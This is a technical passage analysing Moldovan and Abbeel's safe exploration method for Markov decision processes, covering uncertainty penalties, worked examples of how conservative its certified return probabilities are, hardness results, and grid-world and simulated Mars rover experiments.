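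The penalty has a simple interpretation in terms of total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. This distance equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the individual probabilities. Since both distributions add up to 1, the amounts by which P exceeds p add up to the same total as the amounts by which it falls short. The distance is therefore also the total shortfall, −Σₛ′ min(0, P − p). Averaging over the belief gives

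σ(s,a) = −E_β[ TV( P(·|s,a), p(·|s,a) ) ],

where TV is the total variation distance. The penalty for an action is thus the expected distance between its true next-state distribution and the one in the mean model. It lies between −1 and 0. Chance alone carries no penalty. If the agent knows that an action leads to the trap with probability 0.2, then σ = 0, although the action is dangerous. In the example with a mild and a harsh model, the true risk differs from the mean risk of 0.2 by 0.1 either way, so σ = −0.1 for each search.

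A move in Moldovan and Abbeel's grid worlds either succeeds or leaves the agent where it is. If the move succeeds with probability q under the belief, the distance is 1 − q in the MDPs where it succeeds and q in the others. The penalty is −[q(1−q) + (1−q)q] = −2q(1−q), which is the formula in the paper.

Theorem 2 has a misprint in the version that Moldovan and Abbeel published in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It has "max" in place of "min", which reverses the sign of σ and turns the penalty for uncertainty into a reward. The full version of the paper has "min" in the theorem, and both versions have "min" in the algorithm.

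### A passage that may be blocked

A small example shows how large the correction and the penalty are. The only way home from the field is through a passage, as with the door earlier, but this passage is permanently open with probability 0.8 and permanently blocked otherwise. If the agent tries the passage and fails, it stays in the field. The true return probability from the field is 0.8.

The mean model again treats the attempts as independent and makes return certain, after an average of 1/0.8 = 1.25 attempts.

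Lemma 3 requires the covariance for each attempt. The value of being home is 1 in both MDPs, so only staying in the field contributes. If the passage is open, the agent stays with probability 0 and the field has value 1. If the passage is blocked, the agent stays with probability 1 and the field has value 0. The covariance is therefore 0 − 0.2 × 0.8 = −0.16. Over 1.25 attempts this totals −0.2, which brings the return probability back to 0.8.

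Theorem 2 gives a penalty of −2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.32 per attempt, which totals −0.4 over 1.25 attempts. The certified return probability is therefore 0.6.

| Calculation | Adjustment per attempt | Total over 1.25 attempts | Return probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean model alone | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Mean model with Lemma 3 | −0.16 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Mean model with Theorem 2 | −0.32 | −0.4 | 0.6 |

With the misprinted "max", the supposed lower bound would be 1.4.

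Half of the penalty comes from the MDP in which the passage is open. Here an attempt is more likely to succeed than in the mean model and less likely to leave the agent in the field. Home and the field both have value 1 when the passage is open, so nothing needs to be subtracted, but Theorem 2 subtracts 0.2 × 1 in case home is worthless and the field valuable. The other half comes from the MDP in which the passage is blocked. The probability of success there is 0.8 lower than in the mean model, and the worst-case assumption is correct because the agent ends up in a field from which it cannot return.

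The same calculation works for any probability q > 0 that the passage is open. The expected number of attempts is 1/q, so the certified value is 1 − 2q(1−q)/q = 2q − 1. The certified probability of failure is 2(1 − q), twice the true probability of 1 − q. When q is at most 0.5, the bound is zero or negative and certifies nothing. The gap can widen when several uncertain passages lie in a row.

Moldovan and Abbeel's experiments fit this calculation. In the grid world where return from the east is possible with probability 0.8, their explorer goes east only if δ is at most 0.6. They report that the method overestimates the probability of failure by a factor of two here, which matches a true value of 0.2 and a certified value of 0.4. More generally, they say the penalty in their grid worlds was twice as large as a tight bound would need.

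### The two stages under uncertainty

Moldovan and Abbeel apply Theorem 2 twice, once to the way back and once to the way out.

The first stage finds the return policy. The agent earns 1 on reaching home, as before, but now pays the penalty for every uncertain action it takes on the way there. The best achievable value v(s) satisfies v(s₀) = 1 and, for every other state,

v(s) = maxₐ [ σ(s,a) + Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) v(s′) ].

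This is an ordinary planning problem in the mean model. Its solution is a lower bound on the return probability from s, averaged over the belief.

If the agent is unsure where its actions lead inside a trap, the penalties can add up without limit and v(s) becomes minus infinity. This is still a valid lower bound, but it is useless. An outbound policy that might reach even one such state would be inadmissible. Since a return probability is never negative, we can require v(s) ≥ 0, as in the linear program for known dynamics. This amounts to letting the agent give up and accept a value of zero.

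The second stage finds the outbound policy. It maximises the same exploration reward as before, with flow equations that use the mean transition probabilities p, subject to

Σₛ Σₐ x(s,a) [ (1−γ)v(s) + γσ(s,a) ] ≥ δ.

The left side is the certified return probability. The factor γ multiplies the penalty because exploration continues after each step only with probability γ. The penalty covers outbound uncertainty even when the return is certain, because the agent's position at recall depends on which MDP is true.

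The stages can safely be solved separately. The return policy affects the second stage only through v(s), and because the weights x(s,a) are never negative, a higher v(s) can only make the constraint easier to satisfy. If the agent knows the transition probabilities, every σ is zero and the program reduces to the exact one for known dynamics.

In the example with a mild and a harsh model, the return is certain from home and from the field, so only the outbound penalty matters. Each discounted search lowers the certified return probability by 0.16 because of the mean risk of the trap, and by a further 0.08 because of the penalty. The coin-tossing policy makes 1.11 discounted searches, so its certified return probability is 0.73, although the true one is 0.83. The linear program therefore excludes it at δ = 0.8. Among policies that always leave home, the best permitted one searches with probability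 0.375 on each visit to the field, and its true return probability is 0.87.

Standard methods solve both stages quickly, and Moldovan and Abbeel used linear programming over occupancy measures in their experiments. They describe the method as almost as efficient as planning in a known MDP. On the Mars terrain, a grid of 50 by 100 squares, planning one step took 1.6 seconds on average without a safety constraint. With the constraint, it took 5.9 seconds at δ = 0.98, 10.9 seconds at δ = 0.90 and 4.6 seconds at δ = 0.70. Planning with the constraint therefore took about three to seven times as long, a modest increase for a problem whose exact version is NP-hard. But the agent has to plan again after every step, so at 5.9 seconds per step, planning the 15,000 steps of the simulation would take about a day.

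### What the agent does at each step

Algorithm 1 in the paper embeds these two stages in a loop. On each pass, the agent goes through the following steps:

1. It observes its surroundings, updates its belief and sets the home state s₀ to the state it is now in.
2. It computes the exploration bonuses and the uncertainty penalties from the new belief.
3. It solves the first stage to find the return policy and the values v(s).
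4. It solves the second stage to find the outbound policy.
5. It looks at the actions to which the outbound policy gives positive probability in the current state, and takes the one with the highest certified return probability.

The loop stops when all the exploration bonuses are zero, because there is then nothing left to explore.

Planning again after every step lets the agent use what it has seen so far. In one grid world, a move to the south-east at first counts as unsafe because the agent knows of no way back. After seeing more of the map, the agent finds that the move is safe. The home state moves with the agent, so each new plan certifies a return to the agent's latest position, not necessarily to where it started.

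The rule for choosing an action addresses a practical problem. Moldovan and Abbeel found that following the randomised policy sometimes led to random walks, which explored inefficiently. Their agent therefore does not draw an action at random. It compares the candidates by

q(s,a) = (1−γ)v(s) + γσ(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) w(s′),

where w(s′) is the certified return probability of an agent that continues with the outbound policy from s′. The published algorithm omits the γ in front of the last sum. It should be there, because the second stage multiplies all transition probabilities by γ. At a corner solution, the agent has at most two actions to choose from.

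This rule helps explain why the explorer in the grid world goes east only at δ = 0.6 or below. At a somewhat higher δ, the linear program can still send the agent east with a small probability and keep it on the safe side otherwise, because the constraint applies only to the average. The agent then takes the safer of the two actions and does not go east, so it follows a different policy from the one the linear program optimised.

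### The 2011 version

Moldovan and Abbeel first presented the method at a workshop in 2011, in a more general form. They considered problems in which a single policy must maximise one expected reward while keeping another above a given level, and called them "policy coupling" problems. The second reward could represent the ability to return, a minimum level of performance during exploration, or staying within a set of safe states. If no policy reached the required level, the agent was to ignore exploration and be as safe as possible.

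They showed that policy coupling is NP-hard even when only the transition probabilities are uncertain. In their list of results, they also describe the problem as tractable when the rewards are known, which contradicts the hardness result. The text that follows shows that they meant known transition probabilities, the case in which a linear program is exact.

For the uncertain case, they added the term Σₛ′ (P − p)V_P(s′) to the reward in each MDP. Averaged over the belief, this term becomes the correction in Lemma 3. The term depends on the policy, and they offered two ways to deal with this.

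The first starts with some policy, computes the corrections for it, solves the linear program with those corrections held fixed, and repeats with the new policy. The corrected program is a first-order approximation because it matches the current policy's value and how that value changes with small changes in the occupancy measure. If the process settles on a policy, the corrections are right for that policy, and by Lemma 3 the policy's certified return probability is its true one. The blocked passage, for example, would get its correct value of 0.8.

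Moldovan and Abbeel found that this process worked on some simple problems but can also cycle among policies that may be arbitrarily bad. To prevent this, they limited how far the occupancy measure could move in each round and shrank the limit over time. With the usual Euclidean distance and a limit of 1/i in round i, the method eventually converges to a local optimum, but each round is no longer a linear program. Other distance measures keep each round linear and seemed to work well in practice. In either case, they found it hard to control the number of rounds. Until the process converges, the corrections are those for the previous policy, so an agent that stops early has no guarantee that its current policy is safe.

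The second method replaces V_P with general bounds. If L is a lower bound on all the values and U an upper bound, then

(P − p)V_P ≥ max(0, P − p)·L + min(0, P − p)·U.

(The paper prints the condition on L and U the wrong way round.) Summing over next states and averaging over the belief gives a penalty of −(U − L) times the expected total variation distance. Theorem 2 is the case L = 0 and U = 1. In general, the penalty depends on the gap between L and U as well as on how uncertain the agent is. If the agent knew in advance that every return probability lay between 0.9 and 1, the penalty would be one tenth as large.

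Moldovan and Abbeel used this second method in their 2011 grid worlds, with bounds of 0 and 1. The 2012 paper builds on it and leaves out the iterative method.

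## How conservative the certified return probability is

With a single uncertain passage on the way home, the certified probability of failure is twice the true one. The gap widens when there are several passages, and it can widen much further when the state of one passage is evidence about another. (The figures for the small examples below are again calculations from the definitions, not reported results.)

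### Several passages in a row

Suppose the agent has to go through k passages in a row to get home. Each passage is independently either permanently open, with probability p, or permanently blocked. The agent gets home only if all k are open, so the true return probability is pᵏ.

The certified value comes from the first stage of the linear program. Let v_j be the certified return probability with j passages still to go, so that v₀ = 1. In the mean model, an attempt succeeds with probability p and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Each attempt also incurs the penalty 2p(1−p). Hence

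v_j = −2p(1−p) + p·v_{j−1} + (1−p)·v_j,

which simplifies to v_j = v_{j−1} − 2(1−p). Every passage subtracts the same amount, so the certified value for k passages is 1 − 2k(1−p), or 0 if this is negative. For p = 0.9:

| Passages (k) | True value, independent passages | True value, all open or all blocked together | True value, never more than one blocked | Certified value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
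| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |

With five independent passages, the certified return probability is 0, although the agent would return more than half the time. If the passages are more reliable, the certified value still falls to 0, but only after more of them. With p = 0.99, it reaches 0 at 50 passages, where the true probability is 0.61.

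If a single unknown fact decides the state of all the passages, such as whether snow has closed the whole valley, the true return probability is 0.9 for any number of passages. The certified value is the same as before, because the penalty for a move depends only on the uncertainty about that move. At k = 5, the program certifies a return probability of 0, although the true probability is 0.9.

At high safety levels, the gap between the certified and true return probabilities is small in absolute terms. Certifying independent passages at δ = 0.98 requires 2k(1−p) to be at most 0.02, which makes the true return probability at least 0.99. At δ = 0.7, the same reasoning gives a true value of at least 0.85.

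### Where the gap comes from

Most of the gap for independent passages comes from the worst-case assumption about next-state values. Halving the penalty would make the certified value 1 − k(1−p) (fourth column of the table), which is much closer to the true return probability.

Half the penalty is enough on the return leg when each move either succeeds or leaves the agent where it is. Suppose the return policy always tries the same move in a given square. If the move is open, the square has the same value as the next one, because the agent is sure to get there, so there is nothing to correct. If the move is blocked, the agent stays in the square forever and the square has value 0. If q is the probability that the move is open, the exact correction is −q(1−q) times the average value of the next square when the move is blocked. That value is at most 1, so the correction is never below −q(1−q),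 which is half the penalty −2q(1−q). The argument covers the best return policy in the mean model because that policy never needs to randomise. This agrees with Moldovan and Abbeel's observation that their penalty was twice as large as necessary in the grid worlds.

Other kinds of moves can require the full penalty. Suppose there are two equally likely models. In one, a slide leads to room A but only room B has a way home, and in the other the rooms are swapped. Averaged over the models, each room has a return probability of 0.5, so combining these averages with the mean transition probabilities gives 0.5 for the slide. The true value is 0, because the agent always lands in the room with no way home. The exact correction is therefore −0.5, which equals the penalty. A smaller general penalty would falsely certify some policies.

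The gap also arises partly because the program ignores correlations between transitions. The agent uses these correlations when it updates its belief between plans, but within a plan the program penalises each transition separately and adds up the penalties. The total has to cover the least favourable correlation. For the passages, this is the case where no two are ever blocked in the same model, so the probability that at least one is blocked equals the sum of their individual probabilities, as in the fourth column.

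Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, analysed a similar accumulation of errors. The simulation lemma bounds the error in a policy's value when it is computed in an imperfect model. The usual proofs add a new error at every step, and over a long run these can add up to more than 1, which is impossible for a probability. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the true and imperfect models' distributions over states, meaning the probability they have in common. If the total variation distance between the models' next-state distributions is at most τ in every state, each step preserves at least a fraction 1−τ of the overlap, so at least (1−τ)ᵗ remains after t steps. This bound shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative, just as pᵏ stays positive when 1 − 2k(1−p) does not.

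Their remedy does not carry over directly to a belief. The lemma compares two fixed models, and τ limits the difference between them in every state. The penalty σ is an average over many models, and different passages may be blocked in different models. Suppose the agent must cross ten passages to get home and exactly one is blocked, with each equally likely to be the one. Each passage is open with probability 0.9, and multiplying these probabilities gives 0.35, but the agent can never get home. A bound that multiplied the probabilities would therefore be unsafe, while the program correctly certifies 0. To do better than addition, a method needs information about how the transitions are correlated.

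The program also keeps the belief fixed within a plan. A single attempt would reveal whether a passage is open, but the plan treats a second attempt as equally uncertain and applies the penalty again. For one passage with p = 0.9, this raises the penalty only slightly, from 0.18 for one attempt to 0.2 for the expected 1/0.9 attempts. With p = 0.5, it doubles the penalty from 0.5 to 1.

The repeated charges are necessary because they cancel the fresh chance of success that the mean model gives each attempt. With p = 0.3, charging only once would certify 1 − 0.42 = 0.58, almost twice the true value. A planner would not need the penalty if its state recorded whether each passage is untried, open or blocked, and the return probability would then be exactly pᵏ. But k passages have 3ᵏ possible records, which is 243 for five passages and about 3.5 billion for twenty.

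Ignoring both correlations and learning makes the certified return probability most conservative when the agent returns the way it came. Suppose the passage between home and the field is open in both directions with probability 0.9 and blocked in both directions otherwise. The agent tries to go out and waits in the field if it succeeds. This is perfectly safe, because the agent can come back through the passage if it is open and never leaves home if it is blocked.

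The program nevertheless charges for the passage on both legs. The certified return probability from the field is 0.8. With γ = 0.99, the agent makes 1.11 discounted attempts on the way out and is in the field at recall with probability 0.989 in the mean model. The certified value is therefore

0.011 × 1 + 0.989 × 0.8 − 0.99 × 0.18 × 1.11 = 0.60.

The true probability of failure is 0, but the certified probability is 0.40, so no fixed factor limits the overestimate in general. Moldovan and Abbeel's factor of two applies only to cases like the single passage on the way back.

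When the agent tries the passage, or sees enough of the map to determine the passage's state, the penalty disappears from the next plan. The program is therefore most conservative about places the agent has not yet observed.

### The limit on uncertain moves on the way out

The outbound penalty restricts exploration even when return is certain from every state that the agent visits. Set v(s) = 1 for all these states in the safety constraint of the second stage. The terms (1−γ)x(s,a) sum to 1, which leaves

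1 + γ Σₛ Σₐ x(s,a)σ(s,a) ≥ δ.

The total discounted penalty, Σ x(s,a)|σ(s,a)|, can therefore be at most (1−δ)/γ. Since the total number of discounted steps is 1/(1−γ), the average penalty per discounted step can be at most

(1−δ)(1−γ)/γ.

The Mars simulation used γ = 0.999. With δ = 0.98, the average penalty can be at most 0.02 × 0.001/0.999, or about 0.00002. If every step of the plan were a move with the same uncertainty, each move's probability of success would have to be within about 1 in 100,000 of either 0 or 1.

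The agent can instead use its whole allowance on one move. At δ = 0.98, the allowance is 0.02, which covers one immediate attempt at a move that succeeds with probability 0.99. A move that succeeds with probability 0.9 would use 0.18, so the plan can include it with a probability of at most about 0.11. The allowance rises to 0.10 at δ = 0.90 and to 0.30 at δ = 0.70. Each new plan starts with a full allowance, because the program certifies each plan separately.

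Lobel and Parr's result helps show how much of this limit comes from adding up penalties. If the total variation distance is the same number τ at every step, the original simulation lemma, rescaled so that the largest possible value is 1, bounds the error by γτ/(1−γ). Requiring the error to be at most 1−δ gives exactly the outbound limit. Their tight version gives τ ≤ (1−δ)(1−γ)/(γδ), which is larger by a factor of 1/δ. This raises the limit by 2% at δ = 0.98 and 43% at δ = 0.70, so multiplying instead of adding would hardly help a cautious explorer.

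Lobel and Parr prove that their bound is tight with an example that also shows when the limit is appropriate. In one model the agent never leaves a certain state, while in the other it slips from there into a worthless state with probability τ at each step. If the worthless state is a trap, a risk of 0.00002 per step adds up to a probability of almost 0.02 by the time of recall. But the program applies the same limit even when all the possible destinations are harmless.

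At δ = 1, the allowance is zero. Since v(s) never exceeds 1 and σ is never positive, the certified value equals 1 only if return is certified with probability 1 from every visited state and the outbound policy never uses an uncertain transition. The return policy cannot use uncertain transitions either, because they would reduce v(s) below 1.

An agent can still explore under this rule if it can see ahead. In the grid worlds, the agent sees the heights of all neighbouring squares, so it knows whether its next move will succeed, and each move reveals more squares. Moldovan and Abbeel set the safety level to 1 in their 2011 experiments, and the agent still explored the whole region that it could leave and re-enter. An agent that learned about a square only by stepping onto it could not have started exploring.

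### Why some looseness is unavoidable

A better algorithm could improve some of these figures, but no efficient algorithm can stay close to the true value in every case unless P = NP.

This follows from extending the 3SAT construction, in which the best return probability from the state S is zero if the formula cannot be satisfied and positive if it can. Suppose an efficient method always computed a lower bound of at least a fixed fraction c of the true value, say one tenth. The bound would have to be zero if the formula could not be satisfied, since it may not exceed the true value, and positive if the formula could be satisfied. Checking whether the bound is positive would therefore decide 3SAT efficiently, however small c is.

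Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk use the same argument in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) for planning when the agent cannot see the full state. If some policy has a positive value, an approximation within a fixed factor must find one with a positive value, so it also determines whether such a policy exists. They show that for policies that depend only on the current observation, no efficient algorithm can guarantee such an approximation unless P = NP. For policies that can use the whole history over a limited number of steps, such an algorithm would imply P = PSPACE, which is even less likely.

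Moldovan and Abbeel's program avoids the difficulty by certifying a return probability of zero for every formula, whether or not it can be satisfied. In the construction, the exit from each state in a layer is open with probability 0.5, and a single passage with p = 0.5 is enough to reduce the certified value to zero.

This argument does not rule out an efficient method with a small absolute error. In the satisfiable cases, the return probability may be as low as 2⁻ⁿ for a formula with n clauses, so a method could be wrong by a large factor and still be accurate to within 0.01. The argument also does not show that a good bound is hard to find when the true value is near 0.98. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* proves hardness with an absolute margin of error. With only two environments, it is NP-hard to tell whether a strategy can reach its target with given probabilities in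 both, even if a method may give either answer in borderline cases. But the margin in this proof is tiny and shrinks as the problem grows.

Such results also don't imply that every instance is hard. Lusena and colleagues stress that fast algorithms may come close to the best value on many problems, but without a guarantee that they always will. The factor of two for a single passage, for instance, is unrelated to 3SAT, since halving the penalty would remove it without extra computation.

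### Experiments in grid worlds

Moldovan and Abbeel tested how much an agent can explore under this cautious constraint. They ran 1,000 trials on random grids of 10² squares, 500 on 20², 100 on 30² and 20 on 40². Heights again ranged from 1 to 5, and γ was 0.99. To vary how easily an agent could get trapped, they turned a random fraction of the squares, averaging 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6, into inaccessible walls.

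The experiment compared several explorers by the fraction of the grid they uncovered. One was the original R-MAX algorithm, which behaved identically to Near-Bayesian exploration because a visit to a square reveals everything about the moves out of it. Neither gives a bonus for squares the agent can see from a distance. The adapted version of R-MAX gives each move a bonus proportional to the number of unknown neighbouring squares it would reveal. The last explorer combined this bonus with the safety constraint.

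The last two differ only in the constraint, so comparing them isolates its effect. The constrained explorer uncovered more of the grid. Moldovan and Abbeel report medians and quartiles, so the result for small grids does not depend on a few lucky runs. The largest grids had 20 trials, so each outer quarter of the results contains at most five runs, which makes the quartiles rough.

These trials measured exploration, so the evidence on the certified value's accuracy comes from the separate grid world with the risky journey east, where the true value is 0.8 and the certified value is 0.6.

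The conditions also favour the method, because the agent sees neighbouring squares without error and its moves are deterministic once the heights are known.

### The simulated Mars rover

In the second experiment, Moldovan and Abbeel modelled a rover like the Mars Science Laboratory, which has to wait 16.6 minutes for a signal from Earth and can travel about 20 m in that time. They divided a satellite height map of a 2 km by 1 km area into 5,000 squares with sides of 20 m. The rover could move to a neighbouring square if the slope was between 45 degrees downwards and 5 degrees upwards, so it could drive down into a crater whose walls were too steep for it to climb.

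The belief modeled the heights as independent Gaussian variables. Their means came from a smoothed version of the satellite map, and their variances came from the roughness of the terrain around each square plus 0.0625 m² for error in the satellite measurements. The rover could measure the heights of distant squares, with an error that grew with distance. The exploration bonus was larger for squares whose heights were uncertain and which the rover could measure accurately. Each simulation lasted 15,000 steps.

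The table gives the reduction in the entropy of the height model, together with the mean planning time per step and its reported spread:

| Safety constraint | Entropy reduction | Planning time per step (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Certified value at least 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.86 ± 1.47 |
| Certified value at least 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.94 ± 7.14 |
| Certified value at least 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.57 ± 3.19 |
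| Mean-model value at least 0.98 | As poor as with no constraint | 2.55 ± 0.42 |
| None | 3,214 | 1.62 ± 0.26 |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater. The most cautious constrained rover, at δ = 0.98, learned 2.4 times as much, and the one at δ = 0.70 learned 11 times as much. Some caution therefore helped the rover learn, but the rover at 0.98 learned only about a fifth as much as the one at 0.70. The experiment did not measure the actual return probability of the rover at 0.70, but it would have been at least 0.85 if the certified values were as loose as for independent passages.

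The outbound limit shows roughly how cautious the rover had to be at δ = 0.98. The satellite data have an error of about 0.25 m, so the height difference between two neighbouring squares has a standard deviation of at least 0.35 m. A slope of 5 degrees over 20 m is a climb of 1.75 m. For a move to have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being too steep, its expected climb would have to be about 1.5 m below this, or 0.24 m at most, which is a slope of less than 1 degree. Once the rover had measured the next square from 20 m away, with an error of about 2 cm, it could accept an expected climb of up to 1.66 m. Good sensors therefore remove most of the restriction close to the rover, but not further along its route.

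No exploration was possible at δ = 1 because the belief about heights was Gaussian. A Gaussian height can take any value, so no move has a certain outcome, and at δ = 1 the program allows only moves that do.

It also suggests why the constraint on the mean model failed. Under a Gaussian belief, every move has some chance of being passable, including a climb out of a deep crater. Since the mean model treats attempts as independent and the return has no time limit, the agent is certain to return from every square in that model. Every policy therefore satisfies the constraint at 0.98 or any other level, apart from rounding in the computation.

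The Mars results give one entropy figure per setting on one map, with no measure of variation between runs. A single run is enough to show that an unconstrained explorer can get trapped on realistic terrain, and that one can solve the linear program thousands of times for a map of this size. Estimating how often the unconstrained rover would get trapped, or how much caution helps on average, would take more runs. Exploration increased as the required return probability fell from 0.98 to 0.90 to 0.70, which is what one would expect from a looser constraint, but on another map the rover at 0.70 might have been the one to end up in a crater.

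Single runs also provide very little evidence about the safety level itself. A rover with a return probability of 0.70 would usually get home from a single recall, as would one at 0.98. To reject at the 5% level the hypothesis that the return probability is below 0.98, one would need 149 independent recalls without a failure, because 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 0.05. The simulation therefore adds almost no support for the 0.98 guarantee, which depends on the proof and on the belief being right.

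The constrained program is slower, and its planning times are less predictable. At δ = 0.90, their standard deviation is about two thirds of the mean. The naive constraint took 2.55 seconds, so handling the uncertainty took more than half of the time at δ = 0.98. Moldovan and Abbeel also limited the numerical precision to 10⁻⁶ because the solver was otherwise unstable. If this means that each coefficient in the safety constraint can be wrong by up to 10⁻⁶, the certified value, which sums over 1,000 discounted steps, can be wrong by 0.001, or one twentieth of the failure probability that δ = 0.98 allows.

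*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* tested a different method, SafeMDP, at the same coordinates on Mars, and describes Moldovan and Abbeel's linear program as computationally demanding even for small problems. SafeMDP determines which moves are safe separately from which squares the rover can reach and return from, so it can find return routes with a simple graph search. It used 1 m squares instead of 20 m squares, in an area of 120 m by 70 m, and explored over 80% of the safely reachable part in 525 iterations. The two results are not directly comparable, because SafeMDP's rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees and the paper did not run the linear program as a baseline.

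## What averaging over runs and recall times permits

Suppose that the agent knows its transition probabilities, so that the linear program is exact. It still constrains only an average, E[v(S_T)], where v(s) is the best return probability from state s and S_T is the agent's state at recall. This average covers all runs and recall times. (Figures without a named source are again calculations from the definitions.)

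The failure probability at recall is 1 − v(S_T), and the constraint keeps its average at or below 1−δ. By Markov's inequality, the agent is in a state where its failure probability is ε or more in at most a fraction (1−δ)/ε of recalls, because a larger fraction would by itself push the average above 1−δ. At δ = 0.9, the agent could be in a trap at one recall in ten, in a state with an even chance of getting home at one in five, or in a state with failure probability 0.1 at every recall.

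Someone who launches a single mission and cares only whether the agent gets home has no reason to prefer one of these to another. Getting home is a yes-or-no outcome, so its expected value is the probability that it happens. That probability is meaningful for a single mission, even though Moldovan's thesis, *Safety, Risk Awareness and Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, warns that expected returns are a poor objective when there are no restarts, because the law of large numbers does not apply to a single attempt. The average becomes misleading when the operator can choose when to recall the agent, or wants to know how safe it is partway through a run.

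### A trap that comes late

Recall comes at step t or later with probability γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, half of all recalls come within the first 69 steps, so what the agent does much later hardly affects the average.

Suppose δ = 0.95 and a corridor leads from home to a pit 299 steps away. The agent can turn round anywhere in the corridor but cannot get out of the pit. If the outbound policy is always to walk forward, every run enters the pit at step 299. Recall comes at that step or later with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 0.0495. The return probability is therefore about 0.9505, so the policy is 0.95-safe even though every run ends in the pit. If the pit were one step closer, the failure probability would be just above 0.05 and the constraint would exclude the policy.

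Discounting does not deter the agent from the pit either. At step 299, discounting reduces the exploration bonus and the risk by the same factor, so a large enough bonus in the pit still makes the walk worthwhile.

The 0.95 probability of return applies only if the recall time is random and follows the distribution that γ describes. An operator who ends the experiment at step 300 is certain to lose the agent, so Moldovan and Abbeel's informal description of δ-safety, a return with probability δ at any time, does not hold here.

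The constraint does imply a weaker guarantee for each step. Since v(s) is already the highest return probability that any policy can achieve from s, no action leads, on average, to states with a higher one. The average of v(S_t) therefore never rises with t. If recall at step t fails with probability f, recall at any later step fails with probability at least f, and recall comes at step t or later with probability γᵗ. Hence γᵗf ≤ 1−δ, so

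f ≤ (1−δ)/γᵗ.

For δ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99, this gives:

| Step at which recall comes | Highest failure probability the constraint permits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.051 |
| 50 | 0.083 |
| 100 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 0.37 |
| 299 | 1 |

The same argument suggests using a fixed recall time as a remedy. A return probability of 0.95 at step 1,000 implies at least 0.95 at every earlier step. Fixing the time makes the program larger, because the occupancy measure has to count visits at each step separately. A horizon of 1,000 steps needs about 1,000 times as many variables.

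In the Mars simulation, with γ = 0.999 and δ = 0.98, a single plan could lead the rover into a trap with certainty from step 3,911 on, about a quarter of the way through the 15,000 steps. But the rover made a new plan at every step, so it did not follow a single plan for that long.

### A trap entered at random

Now put the trap next to home and give a bonus for entering it. Suppose that γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.9, and that the agent jumps into the trap with probability p at each step and otherwise stays at home. It is still at home at step t with probability (1−p)ᵗ, so its return probability is

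(1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ(1−p)ᵗ = (1−γ) / (1 − γ(1−p)).

This is at least 0.9 for every p up to about 0.0011. At that rate the agent jumps after about 890 steps on average. In two thirds of runs it is in the trap by step 1,000, and if it keeps going it is certain to end up there eventually.

Under Moldovan and Abbeel's definition, a policy can therefore be safe even if it ends up in a sink state with probability 1. In their first counterexample, however, they call a policy unsafe for this reason.

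The agent could instead choose at random once, before it starts, either to jump at the first step, with probability 0.101, or never to jump. Almost 90% of runs then stay out of the trap forever, while none do under the first policy. But as with the single and repeated coin tosses in the field, both policies have the same occupancy measure, here with 90 discounted visits to home and 10 to the trap. The program therefore admits both or neither.

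Algorithm 1 would lead to a third outcome. Its plan gives positive probability to both jumping and staying, so its safest-action rule keeps the agent at home. The agent learns nothing, makes the same plan again and stays home forever. The rule removes the danger here, but the agent collects none of the bonus that the linear program included in the plan's value.

### New plans and renewed risk

The rule gives no protection when the plan takes a risky action with certainty, because there is then no second action to choose. A plan can do this whenever the risk fits within its allowance. Suppose one step leads to a trap with probability r and the agent takes no further risks. Recall comes before the step with probability 1−γ, so the failure probability is γr. The constraint therefore permits a risk of up to (1−δ)/γ in a single step, or about 0.101 at δ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99.

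After that step, Algorithm 1 starts again with a full allowance, whatever risks the agent has already taken.

Suppose an agent is exploring a mountain with a long series of snow bridges. Each bridge collapses under the agent with a known probability of 0.02, and an agent that gets across can return by a safe path. At δ = 0.98 and γ = 0.99, the plan "cross this bridge, then wait" has a failure probability of 0.0198, so it satisfies the constraint. After crossing, the agent can make the same plan for the next bridge. The probability that it survives 100 bridges this way is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13. A single plan to cross all 100, one per step, would have a failure probability of 0.63 and would violate the linear program's constraint.

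In Algorithm 1 as printed, the home state moves with the agent, which can cause a second kind of loss. Suppose the way out is a slope that the agent can descend without risk, but each step back up is fatal with probability 0.02. Going down one step and waiting meets the safety level of 0.98. The new square then becomes home, so the next plan can take the same risk. After 100 steps down, the probability of returning to the original start is again 0.13. With a fixed home, the agent could not have gone beyond the first step, because the return probability from two steps down is only 0.96. A fixed home would not help with the snow bridges, since an agent that has crossed can always get back.

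The stated guarantee does not exclude these outcomes. Moldovan and Abbeel do not report an agent that behaved this way, and whether an agent would do so depends on its bonuses and on which plan the solver outputs. The problem disappears at δ = 1, because an agent that is certain to be able to return from each new home to the previous one is also certain to be able to return to the first.

Replanning can also make the agent safer. After one step in the corridor, the pit is only 298 steps away, and the original plan is no longer permissible. If the agent reached the edge, its plan could include the jump only with a small probability, alongside a safer action, which the rule would choose. So a plan can meet the safety level when the agent makes it and fail the same test later, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

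### Long-run visit frequencies

One could try to avoid the recall time by requiring the agent to spend a certain share of its time at home in the long run. This requirement is also linear in an occupancy measure, here the long-run share of time x(s,a) that the agent spends taking action a in state s. *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs* (Atia, Beckus and colleagues, 2020) studies such requirements. In a multichain MDP, some policy can leave the agent in one of several closed classes, which are groups of states that it never leaves once it enters.

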